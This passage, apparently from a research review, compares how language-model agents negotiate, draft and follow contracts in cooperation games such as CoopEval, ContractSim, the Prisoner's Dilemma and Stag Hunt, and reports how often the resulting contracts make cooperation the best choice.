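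These figures still combine the effects of planning and enforcement, because the players with contracts could also plan together before moving. Testing an unenforced version of the same list of squares would separate the two effects. Enforcement is most valuable when an agent's owner has told it to maximise its own payoff, as a business might. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, unenforced agreements worked at least as well as enforced ones for models that had no instruction to be selfish.

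### Which parts of the formal model carry over

*CoopEval* and *Get It Cooperating* both directly use the basic idea of Christoffersen and colleagues, a voluntary agreement to make zero-sum changes to rewards. The coloured-squares game departs from it slightly, because a player that runs out of chips it has promised in a coded contract scores zero, which destroys reward instead of transferring it. ContractSim departs further by treating a contract as restrictions on what the parties may do, with no automatic transfer if a party ignores them.

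Every system also requires consent, but consent protects an agent only if it can tell a good contract from a bad one. In ContractSim, the models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, and about 15% of the contracts left a party worse off than no deal would have. The failures were concentrated in the settings with the most uncertainty about prices and losses. In one of these settings, only three of nine pairs of models agreed on contracts that benefited both sides, and in another, seven of nine did. A simple bargaining program that gradually lowered its demands found better deals. An agent trained with MOCA has at least played under many contracts before it votes, whereas a language model has to estimate a contract's value from the text.

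Models that write their own terms can in principle choose from a much richer set of contracts than a fixed contract space allows, but they don't necessarily use it well. When Yan and colleagues let GPT-4 agents also choose whom to contract with and for how long, the agents played worse. In ContractSim, the models rarely included clauses for shortages or spoilage. Prompting them to do so produced more clauses but hardly improved the contracts.

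Language models can fail to write a good contract even when it is only a short list of numbers. In *CoopEval*, 94% of draft contracts for Public Goods and 81% for the Prisoner's Dilemma made cooperation at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. In the Trust Game, most models achieved this in only 50% to 67% of their drafts. The second player in that game can keep 20 points instead of sharing them equally, so a contract has to make keeping them more than 10 points less attractive than sharing them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a difference of 2 points is more than enough.

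The assumption of equilibrium play carries over least well to language-model agents. In *CoopEval*'s additional test on Stag Hunt, contracts were the least effective mechanism, although the efficiency theorem predicts that both players will hunt the stag. The average payoff with contracts was 4.33 out of 5, compared with 3.67 without a mechanism and at least 4.71 with each of the other mechanisms. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did no better with contracts than a typical model did without them. In other games, GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was always best but still chose at random, giving unpredictability as its reason.

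A designer can tell whether a failure comes from the contract or from how the agents play without running more games. The contracts in *CoopEval* are short enough that the designer can add their transfers to the payoff table and check whether cooperating is the best choice once everyone has signed. If it is and a model still defects, a better contract is unlikely to help, and the designer should change the prompt or the model.
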